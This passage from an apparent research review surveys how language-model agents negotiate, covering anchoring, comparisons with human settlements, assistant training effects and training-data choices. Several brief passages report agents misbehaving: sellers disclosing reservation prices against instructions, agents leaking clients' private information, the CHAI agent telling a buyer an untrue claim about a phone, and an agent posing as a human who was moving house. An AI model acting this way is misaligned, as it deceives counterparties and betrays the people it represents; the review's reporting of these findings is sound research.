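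Newer models behave similarly. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 games against copies of themselves. The seller's costs lay between 20 and 40 units, the buyer valued the item at between 60 and 80, and the seller always opened. The correlation between the first proposal and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with different costs tended to open at the same round numbers, often 50. That is halfway between the average cost and the average value, so a typical seller who opened there gave up half the surplus before any haggling began.

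These correlations are weaker evidence of anchoring than they look. A buyer who accepted the first price below its limit would produce a perfect correlation without misjudging anything. This measure therefore can't distinguish an assistant that agrees too readily from a buyer whose judgement is distorted by the first number.

Longer reasoning seems to reduce anchoring. When Takenami and colleagues tested different buyers against the same seller, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ, which work through a long chain of thought before they reply, were less susceptible to the seller's anchor. Lieder and Griffiths's account of human anchoring as adjustment that stops early would predict this. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and its prices still followed the first offer closely. Personality did not significantly affect a buyer's susceptibility.

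### Settlements and offers unlike people's

None of these experiments had people negotiate over the same goods, so they can't show whether models are more or less anchored than people. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, instead directly compared where models and people settle within the zone of possible agreement. They took records of people bargaining over a house and gave models similar instructions. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's reservation value $225,000 and the buyer's $235,000. Neither side knew the other's limit. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times.

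| Negotiators | Median price in conversation | Median price when exchanging only numbers |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People settled near $230,000, which divided the $10,000 surplus equally, perhaps because they split the difference between their offers, as people often do on eBay. With two of the models, the buyer got the whole surplus, so these models did not reproduce the human result.

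An accommodating character alone cannot explain why prices favored buyers. If assistant training made both sides equally willing to give in, the price should still end up near the middle. A likelier reason is that sellers often revealed the lowest price they would accept, although their instructions forbade it. Once a buyer has been told that the seller will accept $225,000, it has no reason to offer more. Post-training is at least a plausible source of this habit, because volunteering information is useful in an assistant, even though it loses a seller money. Shah and colleagues also suspect that heavy post-training explains why o4-mini kept trying to build rapport when a firmer approach would have served it better.

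The tactics differed as well. People used active listening and careful questions 30% of the time, more than any other tactic, while each model used them less than 5% of the time. o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people.

The researchers then varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. A better alternative should help the side that has it, but with full information about the house, o4-mini settled at a higher median price when the buyer was in the stronger position ($235,000) than when the seller was ($226,300). GPT-4.1 nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. No people negotiated these versions, but they would probably have done at least as well.

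Four models, all small and cheap when OpenAI released them in 2024 and 2025, are too little evidence for Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. Models also do not always favour the buyer. In Takenami's baseline, which used different goods and instructions, GPT-4o's prices were much closer to the seller's target.

Some odd behaviour looks more like confusion than a habit learned from people. In one of Oh's negotiations, a buyer played by GPT-4o mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 before agreeing. Human buyers generally raise or hold their offers, since withdrawing an offer invites the other side to leave. The researchers saw these reversals mainly in smaller models, and they illustrate them with a single dialogue, so it is hard to say how common they were. The behaviour resembles that of the small network that proposes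 four balls when there are only three, an error it did not copy from people.

Language models can also depart from rationality in the same ways people do, but to a different degree. Shah and colleagues report that Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) ran classic economic games with language models and found them more altruistic than people but less averse to losses. If this weaker loss aversion holds in negotiation, loss framing should cause fewer breakdowns between models than between people.

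### Predicting people and playing like them

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct way to see what assistant training changes. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this for 120 pairs of models from 23 families. They gave each model the record of a game up to each point where a person had to decide, and measured the probability the model gave to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject". Then they calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with what people had done.

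Predicting how people bargain and bargaining like them are different tests. People accept an offer of $2 out of $10 about half the time. A model that plays only for money always accepts, so it earns more than people do, but its choices predict theirs poorly. A model that gives acceptance a probability of 50% predicts people well, but if a developer lets it choose moves with those probabilities, it rejects half of the $2 offers. A model can also learn how people behave without using that information when it plays, so accurate predictions don't show that it will bargain like them.

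The 10,050 decisions came from four kinds of game that lasted several rounds. The bargaining game followed Rubinstein's model. The negotiation game was haggling over the price of one item. In the persuasion game, a buyer had to decide for 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's description of a product. The last kind consisted of two simple games of cooperation and coordination, each repeated ten times. The researchers also tried one-shot games and choices between lotteries. After discarding pairs in which the models' answers were unusable or neither predicted people even moderately well, they counted which model in each pair predicted better:

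| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated cooperation and coordination | 81 | 13 |
| *All games of several rounds* | *213* | *22* |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The reversal also occurred within the longer games. In the first round of the bargaining game, the post-trained model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. The history of a game therefore seems to matter, and Shapira and colleagues suggest reciprocity and retaliation as the reason. For example, a person who has just received two insulting offers may refuse a third that they would have accepted at the start.

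A post-trained model might output its best answer instead of a prediction of what a person would do, so the researchers asked both versions for that prediction. The base model still won 105 comparisons to 3 in the bargaining and negotiation games. It also kept its lead when both versions received the same plain text or the same chat format. The lead grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference between the two correlations rose from 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

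The total of 213 to 22 overstates the amount of independent evidence, since many of the models are closely related. The people in these games also played against language models, usually without knowing it. Correlation ignores the overall level of a forecast, so a model that overestimated acceptance by the same amount everywhere would score as well as one that got the level right. This test could therefore miss the agreeableness that made earlier agents poor bargainers.

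The result is good evidence that base models learn how people behave over the course of a negotiation, but it does not show that they learn people's mistakes in particular. Refusing a third insulting offer may be sensible if it makes the opponent improve the fourth, and a model scores the same for predicting a refusal whether or not the refusal was a mistake.

### What assistant training keeps and removes

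Shapira and colleagues explain the change with a formula for training that rewards approved answers while holding the model close to its starting point. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the base model gives to a reply *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the reply's score with raters, the ideal result of this training gives *y* a probability proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

where a smaller *β* lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a base model has learned that people refuse $2 out of $10 half the time, and that raters score a gracious acceptance one point above an angry refusal. If *β* is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4, and refusals fall from 50% to 12%.

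The same formula implies that training doesn't change behavior that raters don't notice. Suppose the base model asks about the other side's priorities in 10% of negotiations and otherwise goes straight to a near-even split of the books, hat and balls. Both kinds of conversation are polite and end in a deal that looks fair. A rater who doesn't see both sets of point values would probably score them equally, so the model would still ask in only 10% of negotiations. Assistant training should therefore weaken anger and retaliation, which are visible and unpleasant, more than anchoring or a fixed-pie belief, which don't make a conversation look unusual. The experiments on anchoring are consistent with this theoretical prediction, but they involve only a single price, so they can't show whether a model believes in a fixed pie.

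The word "normative" in the paper's title covers both what raters approve of and what game theory recommends. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to theory, with an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, and raters seem unlikely to have rewarded that. Post-training may instead make models better at giving the textbook answer to a textbook game, a possibility the researchers also consider.

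Two studies of biases outside negotiation appear to trace them to different stages of training. Itzhak and colleagues (2024) found, as Shapira and colleagues summarise it, that training models to follow instructions introduces cognitive biases absent from base models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped the instruction data between models that had learned from different text. Models that shared their original training resembled each other in their biases more than models that shared only the instruction data. The findings are compatible if the original text largely determines which biases a model is prone to, and instruction training determines how strongly they show. A bias may also go undetected in a base model that rambles or ignores the question, and become measurable once the model answers properly.

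A model that bargains in Punjabi should draw more on what it learned from Punjabi text, so comparing languages is another way to look for inherited bargaining habits. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku play against one another in four languages under the same rules. In a version of the ultimatum game, the first offer averaged 43 out of 100 in English and 38 in Punjabi. Responders accepted 93% of proposals in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. But in a price negotiation, the language made no significant difference to how buyer and seller divided the surplus.

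These differences could come from the bargaining norms in each language's texts, but they could equally come from weaker skills in languages with less training text, or from assistant training done mostly in English. Deciding between these explanations would require data from Punjabi and Gujarati speakers playing the same game, which the study doesn't include.

### Agents that traded real goods

In most of these simulations nobody owned the goods or wanted the money, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had models trade on behalf of real people. In December 2025, the company's model Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled for a week without consulting anyone, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the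 goods afterwards.

The company ran four versions of the market at once, although only one counted. In two of them, a random half of the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Those differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

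People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Their satisfaction reflected the price no better than it does when people bargain for themselves.

Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. A high asking price is itself an anchor, so the adjustment may hide part of the effect of tough selling, although these sellers may also have asked for more because their items were better. Takenami's sellers gained a great deal from one specific instruction to open high,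 so a concrete tactic may work where a general request to be tough does not.

Some of the agents' talk came straight from human conversation. When negotiating over the broken bicycle, advertised at $75, one buyer's agent proposed to "meet in the middle at $55", although nobody had yet offered less than $75 and there was no second price to set a middle. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and they agreed. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologised for a late reply, saying life had been busy with "moving into my new place". The agent had no home, and nobody had told it about a move. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. This is probably the clearest trace of human text in any of these experiments, and it remained after all of the model's training as an assistant. It was only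 a matter of style, though, and the two agents still made a good arrangement.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed with a more controlled market in which employees from six offices each gave away a book. Their agents learned what they liked from a five-minute chat and then traded with each other. Each person also ranked ten books, which let the company check how well the agent had learned their preferences. The agents ordered 61% of book pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the company reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

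The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about what people wanted. An agent wrongly informed that its owner prefers thrillers to histories will make a sensible swap for the wrong book. This bounded rationality comes from limited information, not from copying human mistakes.

### Separating poor information from poor reasoning

When two models negotiate, each is affected by its partner's errors as well as its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoid the partner's errors by replacing the partner with a program whose reservation value, urgency and attitude the evaluator knows. They tested 13 agents, including frontier models from the major developers, in 1,800 price negotiations each. Some negotiations had no zone of possible agreement, so the test would reveal an agent that always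 closed a deal.

The frontier models closed nearly all the deals worth making, but they differed in how much surplus they captured, how well they used the other side's remarks, how accurately they estimated its limits, and whether they followed the rules. Failure to reach agreement, a common problem for the earlier agents, is therefore no longer the main weakness of strong models in a simple price negotiation.

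The method also divides an agent's shortfall by cause. Suppose an agent earns $20 on average when it has to judge the partner for itself. It earns $26 when given the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would draw from the conversation, and $30 when given the partner's true limit, urgency and attitude. The best possible strategy against this partner earns $40. Then $6 of the shortfall comes from poor inference, $4 from uncertainty that no reasoning could remove, and $10 from failing to use what the agent knows. Human transcripts rarely allow this separation. The method cannot identify where a fault came from, but inherited bad judgement would have to appear in the $6 or the $10.

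### Inheritance and its rivals

The evidence that models inherited a bias from people is strongest for anchoring. It affects models from several developers, pulls prices in the same direction as it does for people, and largely persists after a warning. But Takenami, Oh, Ríos and their colleagues all tested post-trained models, so some of the effect they measured may come from an assistant's readiness to agree. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of one model in the camera negotiation could settle this. If the final price followed the opening price equally closely in both versions, assistant training could not be the cause.

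The case for assistant training as the cause is strongest where models give away their reservation value or try to please an opponent who has done nothing to earn it. People in the same house negotiation settled in the middle, so their behaviour would not teach a model to hand over the whole surplus. But this evidence is also indirect, since Shah and colleagues had no base models to compare. Shapira's experiment included base models and shows that post-training moves a model's predictions away from what people do, but not that the model then bargains worse. If post-training removes spiteful refusals, the client may be better off.

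A good part of the remaining trouble has a source other than human text or assistant training. Models' own limits in tracking offers and reading an opponent also matter, though those limits have been shrinking as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the same company and both had assistant training, yet one got consistently better prices than the other. Ríos and colleagues likewise found that models had different strengths. With a seller's cost of 40 and a buyer's value of 60, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as either. Human text alone should not produce differences this large between models that learned from much the same text.

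For large language models, the weakest step of the inheritance argument is the fourth, which assumes that later training removes nothing the model learned from people. Post-training removes some of it and adds habits that few human negotiators have. The third step is stronger because base models learn human behaviour in detail. This knowledge may still help an agent anticipate people, even if the agent doesn't bargain as they do.

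## Which training data to choose, and what each choice costs

Developers who don't want an agent to repeat people's poor deals can change what it learns from. They can discard the human transcripts that ended badly, estimate which moves in them improved the outcome, or hire better negotiators to produce new transcripts. They can also have models write the transcripts, or skip transcripts and train the agent by trial and error. Each option fixes a problem with the original transcripts but introduces a new one.

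### Keeping the transcripts that ended well

The simplest option is to score every transcript, discard the low-scoring ones and imitate the rest. The obvious score is the number of points the imitated party earned. Filtering this way can select bad habits, because it keeps transcripts where a risky move worked and discards those where the same move failed.

Suppose that 100 transcripts of the books, hat and balls task contain these proposals by A:

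| A's proposal | Times tried | Times accepted | A's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–3 | 40 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 8–6 | 20 | 19 | 7.6 |
| 5–5 | 40 | 40 | 5 |

An agent that imitates A faithfully, and meets similar partners, will do very differently depending on which transcripts the developer keeps:

| Transcripts used for training | Agent's average points |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 4.4 |
| All 100, each weighted by A's points | 5.3 |
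| Those in which A earned at least 8 | 5.8 |
| Those in which A earned 9 | 2.25 |
| Those worth at least 14 points to both parties together | 7.6 |

The strictest filter on A's own score produces the worst agent. It keeps the dialogues with the ten partners who accepted the 9–3 demand and deletes those with the thirty who walked away, so the agent learns to make a demand that usually fails.

Filtering by joint score works best here, but it can make an agent too generous. In the published CaSiNo conversation, a strict filter would rank a 15–27 split above the 19–22 deal that the campers reached. The first camper would lose 4 points so that the second could gain 5, and a client would probably object to that. Nash's formula would rank 19–22 higher. When price is the only issue, the joint score is the same at every price, so it is useless as a filter.

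Any of these filters also removes refusals, because a negotiation without a deal scores zero. Transcripts of human bargaining already contain few justified refusals, and filtering leaves even fewer. A developer can keep justified refusals only if the data include both negotiators' reservation values. Filtering also shrinks the data. Keeping only the Pareto-optimal deals in DealOrNoDeal would leave about 3,600 of its 5,808 dialogues.

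Filtering for successful dialogues can work well when the supply of dialogues is unlimited. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had language models play Deal or No Deal against themselves, trained them on the successful games and repeated the cycle, with separate runs for cooperative, competitive and mixed objectives. Scores in self-play rose 14 to 17 times, and scores with people were 2.5 to 6 times those of the untrained models. Multiples this large are possible only when the starting scores are very low. The filtered dialogues also came from models, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering human transcripts would help.

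### Estimating what each move is worth

Offline reinforcement learning uses the failures that a filter throws away. It learns from a fixed collection of past conversations, without holding new ones, and estimates the average result of each move. In the example above, it would value the 9–3 demand at 2.25 points and the 8–6 proposal at 7.6, so it would choose the 8–6 proposal.

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, applied this to haggling, using the CraigslistBargain dialogues. Their agent played the seller and worked as follows:

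1. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate the dialogues with a placeholder in place of each price.
2. They trained a second network to estimate how much reward would follow any given reply.
3. During a negotiation, the language model drafted five messages and the program drew five prices. The second network scored all 25 combinations, and the agent picked one at random, favouring those with high scores.

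The second network learned by comparing its estimate for each reply in the data with a target. If *s* is the conversation so far, *a* the seller's reply, *r* any reward that follows immediately and *s′* the conversation after the buyer answers, the target is

*r* + *γ* × (the highest estimated value of any next reply in *s′*)

where *γ*, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. Taking the highest estimate is risky, because the network has never seen the results of most possible replies. Suppose that ten untried replies are all worth 5, and the network's estimates are off by up to 2 in either direction. The highest of the ten will very likely exceed 6, and training will then spread this false optimism to earlier moves. Verma and colleagues therefore considered only replies that the language model might write. They also tested two further safeguards, one that lowered the value of replies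 absent from the data and one that kept prices close to those of human sellers. All three versions performed about equally well.

They tested the agent against five simulated buyers, counting a failed sale as zero revenue:

| Seller | Sales closed | Average revenue as a share of the list price |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, best version | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| The same language model without the value estimates | 32.9% | 0.21 |
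| Lewis and colleagues' imitation agent | 43.2% | 0.28 |
| Lewis and colleagues' reinforcement learner | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| He and colleagues' agent, rewarded for its own gain | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| He and colleagues' agent, rewarded for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |

The first two rows differ only in the value estimates, so the improvement is good evidence that human transcripts contain more useful information than imitation extracts. Most of it came from closing more sales. Prices in completed sales rose less, from about 64% of the list price to about 76%. The agent was also consistent, whereas He and colleagues' selfish agent sold at full price to two of the buyers and sold almost nothing to the other three.

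Sixteen people then negotiated with CHAI and two other agents and rated CHAI the most coherent and human-like, though such ratings measure conversation more than bargaining. When a person asked to rent a $3,395 flat for $3,000, CHAI insisted on $3,300, while the plain language model offered it for $2,200.

CHAI's new faults came mostly from the reward. A sale scored ten times the price as a fraction of the list price, and a rejection scored −20. A seller with a firm offer of 70% of the list price should therefore hold out for the full price only if the chance of getting it is above 90%. Without the penalty for rejection, that threshold would be 70%. The penalty gave the agent a reason to settle early that did not come from the human data. The agent also had no reason to be truthful, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. In one conversation, it told the buyer that it had used a phone for only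 a month, which the advertisement did not mention.

Agents trained offline on human dialogues also keep some human limits. CHAI drew its prices from between 70% and 100% of the previous offer because human sellers mostly stayed in that range. Offline learning can pick out the best of what people tried, but the data contain no evidence about a package offer that nobody made.

Later results are mixed. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) rebuilt a CHAI-style agent, which uses offline reinforcement learning, and an imitation agent from the same data. Each agent sold a used car to a buyer played by GPT-4. The seller could accept no less than $12,500, and the buyer could pay no more than $13,500. The imitation agent got an average price of $12,978, and the reinforcement learning agent got $13,224, or about 72% of the surplus. Shea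 and Yu ranked the reinforcement learning agent lower because they wanted equal gains and its deals were more lopsided. For a client who only wants a high price for a car, the ranking should be reversed. They also note that developers may have to collect human data again for each new kind of negotiation.

### Hiring better negotiators

Verma and colleagues argue that supervised learning requires optimal data and cannot exceed human performance. The second claim is too strong, since the chess models trained on weak players outperformed those players. But where most people make the same mistake, skilled negotiators are the obvious source of better examples. A negotiator who routinely asks about priorities and proposes packages can give an agent examples that filtering would not find in dialogues between hurried crowd workers.

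A developer recruiting negotiators has to decide which skill to look for. Experienced eBay users got better prices but missed more worthwhile trades, and professional negotiators were still affected by framing. A good record of closing deals is also a poor qualification if the client should have refused some of them. It seems safer to recruit people who do well on tasks with known values, where the developer can measure joint gains and justified refusals directly.

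Experts' transcripts also have gaps. Two experts bargaining will rarely insult each other, lose track of the offers or repeat an absurd demand. An agent trained on their conversations may respond badly to a partner who does, and its errors can then compound. Pairing experts with ordinary people would help, as would including cases with no zone of possible agreement. Transcripts also record an expert's refusal without the reason for it. If she walked away because she knew another buyer was coming, an agent trained without that information will learn to refuse at the wrong time.

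Experts can also write down their advice, which is much cheaper than recording them. Bergemann and colleagues put expert tactics into the instructions of every agent they tested, including opening aggressively, making smaller and smaller concessions, and being prepared to walk away. This did little to standardise the agents' behaviour.

### A tournament of negotiating models

Before training anything, Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament to find out what good bargaining by models looks like. Five models each played buyer and seller against all five, including copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, 400 of which had a zone of possible agreement, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to bargain. They made binding offers through separate commands, which distinguished offers from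 prices mentioned in conversation.

These are the results where a deal was possible. Shares of surplus cover completed deals only.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Seller's opening price, as a multiple of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2.06 |
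| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 2.14 |

OpenAI's o3 got better terms without making fewer deals, though a tough negotiator might be expected to lose some. As a seller, it opened at three times its limit and then conceded faster than any other model, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. As a buyer, it conceded the least. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller finds out during the talks how much each buyer will pay. That interpretation is consistent with o3 taking 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% against a copy of itself.

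Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share, yet it also made the fewest deals. With only five models, though, it's hard to separate the effect of these tactics from general ability. o3, for example, also reasons at length before each move, and that may explain its results instead.

When there was no zone of possible agreement, models seldom accepted a loss as buyers, but some did as sellers. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 itself never sold at a loss. The choice of model to write training transcripts therefore affects how the negotiators in them respond to pressure.

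### Imitating a model, then practising

Bergemann and colleagues next tried to train two smaller models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, to negotiate well. They generated the training data without human negotiators, by having DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with a copy of itself. They then filtered the transcripts and trained the Qwen models to reproduce each turn.

During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted each negotiation eight times against GPT-4.1, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. The table shows how each version did against GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. Each cell is the average share of surplus with failed negotiations counted as zero, calculated by multiplying the deal rate by the average share in completed deals.

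| Agent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% × 22% = 16% | 86% × 41% = 35% | 70% × 20% = 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% × 33% = 26% | 70% × 61% = 43% | 78% × 32% = 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% × 23% = 23% | 72% × 45% = 32% | 96% × 22% = 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% × 39% = 38% | 49% × 58% = 29% | 99% × 40% = 40% |

Imitation raised every agent's share of surplus, roughly doubling it in most cases, but three of the four agents closed fewer deals. The weakest agent, the 8B buyer, improved on both measures, perhaps because it first had to learn to negotiate coherently. Reinforcement learning then reversed these changes, leaving all four agents close to where they had started. The same happened against o3-mini, which the agents had not faced in training.

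Imitation also appears to have taught the 8B buyer to scale its offers to an item's value. On the items worth least to the buyer, it got 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini before training and 31.5% after, about as much as on expensive items. Memorised prices would not have helped, because the items and the opponent were new.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for what followed. An agent could earn up to 0.5 points each for writing valid commands, for commands that ran properly and for consistent offers, plus its share of the surplus. It earned no surplus points for either walking away or accepting a loss. If the bicycle seller, whose limit is $60, can get only $55, she should refuse, but this reward treats refusing and accepting alike. The agents learned to close deals because doing so might add points and could never subtract any.

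This fits the cases in which no deal was worthwhile. Against GPT-4.1, imitation cut the rate at which the 8B seller accepted a loss from 4% to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%. Against o3-mini, the rate reached 6.5%. This also fits the 14B seller, which had been walking away from half of the good deals.

This explanation fits the other three agents less well. The last figure in each cell of the table is the surplus part of the reward, averaged over negotiations. Reinforcement learning *lowered* that figure for both buyers and for the 8B seller, so these agents got worse at something they were rewarded for. Formatting and consistency made up as much as 1.5 of the 2.5 available points, and the agents may have gained there what they lost on price. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising losing deals, varying the opponents, and teaching agents to respect their limits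 before teaching them to seek surplus. Giving the surplus more weight in the reward also seems worth trying.

### Who taught the model that wrote the transcripts

Synthetic transcripts avoid hurried crowd workers, but the model that writes them may still have human biases. DeepSeek-R1 learned from human text before it negotiated with itself, and its instructions contained tactics written by human experts. Any bias it kept from these sources, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned, can pass to every model that imitates it.

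A model that generates training dialogues can also pass on habits from its own training as an assistant. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that even leading models routinely gave up contested positions after slight resistance, and that some disclosed a client's private information without being asked. An agent trained on transcripts from such a model would learn a softness that few human negotiators have. A developer can filter the transcripts by outcome, but must again choose between selecting for a negotiator's own score and selecting for the joint score.

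Synthetic transcripts have one advantage, which is that they can include the reasoning that human transcripts lack. Hua and colleagues had models write down what the partner seemed to want, then make a move, then predict the partner's next action. Small models that imitated all three steps did better in every negotiation task than models that imitated only the moves. Good outcomes were related to predicting the partner's next action but not to inferring the partner's preferences.

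A small dataset can train a better seller than a much larger one. Shea and Yu trained a model on 108 transcripts written by GPT-4, and it sold the used car in their experiment for $13,156 on average. That was more than a model trained to imitate thousands of Craigslist dialogues got, and close to the offline learner's average.

People can also contribute by judging negotiations. Oh and colleagues asked 180 crowd workers to compare pairs of negotiations between models and say which buyer had done better. A score based on profit alone matched their choice about 68% of the time. The match rose to about 80% when the score also counted how far the price had fallen and whether the buyer got the item it wanted. Using this broader score as feedback raised deal rates in several models. It gives less credit to an agent that buys the wrong camera because it is cheap. But the judges had no stake in the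 deal, and they could only choose between conversations that models had produced.

### Practice for a computed payoff

The remaining option is reinforcement learning without demonstrations, where the reward is a formula for the value of a deal. Green and Plunkett's eBay agent learned this way, though its practice partner was built from human records. More recent agents usually practise against other language models.

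Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained models of four sizes from Google's Gemma 4 family to act as sellers. Each negotiation covered a contract with seven to ten terms, some of which left room for logrolling. A completed contract scored between 0 and 1 for the seller, and a failed negotiation scored −0.3. The sellers trained against two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested each version in 1,152 negotiations against two buyers not used in training, GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

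They used two learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model:

| Parameters | Untrained | Trained at the standard rate | Trained at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the standard rate, the larger models gained more and the smallest had no detectable gain. At triple the rate, all four gained, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most. It finished about even with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which scored 0.515 and 0.504 as sellers. A small model that fails to learn may therefore need different settings. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models differ from the larger ones in design, so the table doesn't show how gains depend on size.

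Much of what the sellers gained came from the buyers. At the standard rate, the buyer's loss was 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the largest. At triple the rate, the loss was about half the gain, and the two sides' combined total rose. The larger sellers, rewarded for their own payoff, learned mostly to claim value, and how much value they also created depended on the rate.

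These sellers also learned a familiar human tactic, opening with specific terms, without any human demonstrations of it. The untrained 12-billion model proposed specific terms in its first message in 2.4% of negotiations. After training at triple the rate, it did so in 76.6%, and the largest model did so almost every time. Their openings covered most of the contract and strongly favoured the seller. Language models tend to be swayed by a first offer, so the sellers seem to have learned to exploit their partners' anchoring. That doesn't fully explain their gains, because the 4.5-billion model gained the most while opening this way in only 20.7% of cases.

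In another run, at ten times the standard rate, the smallest model's average score rose by 0.050, but its messages became repetitive and garbled. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and nothing detectable against Claude Sonnet 5. Both practice partners had been GPT models, so it had probably learned what works on that family, although a test with one buyer from each family can't rule out that the difference is specific to these two models. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", nine in ten contained stray fragments of code, and when talks failed, it had usually repeated the same refusal until time ran out.

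The reward also prevented sellers from learning when to walk away, because failure scored −0.3, which was worse than any possible contract. This scoring suits a test of bargaining over terms, but it would be dangerous for an agent with a real reservation value.

Other recent experiments confirm that practice can make strong bargainers. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter buyer was tested against a GPT-5.4 seller that it had not trained against. Training raised the buyer's average reward from −0.27 to 0.41 and its deal rate from 60.5% to 75%. GPT-5.4 averaged a reward of 0.18 as the buyer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seller that could talk to several buyers at once. After training, the seller approached all three buyers with a product that cost $18.75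 and had a list price of $34.99, held its price, and sold it for about $32.50 to the buyer who valued it most. Before training, it had approached fewer buyers and found the best one no more often than chance.

An agent trained through practice needs a new simulation for each kind of negotiation, just as an agent trained by imitation needs new transcripts. Hua and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six tasks, including DealOrNoDeal, CaSiNo and calendar scheduling. It matched or beat much larger GPT models on the tasks it had practised. Its skills carried over between tasks with a similar structure, but not to tasks that resembled none of the others.

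Agents trained without transcripts are also shaped by human language, because every model in these experiments, like its partners, had been trained on human text before practice began. A developer could instead train against the rule-following partners that Zhang and colleagues built for testing, and would then know exactly what the agent was exploiting. These partners come in six families that range from candid to hostile and vary in how trustworthy their remarks are, but they are only as realistic as their rules.

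### Matching the data to the purpose
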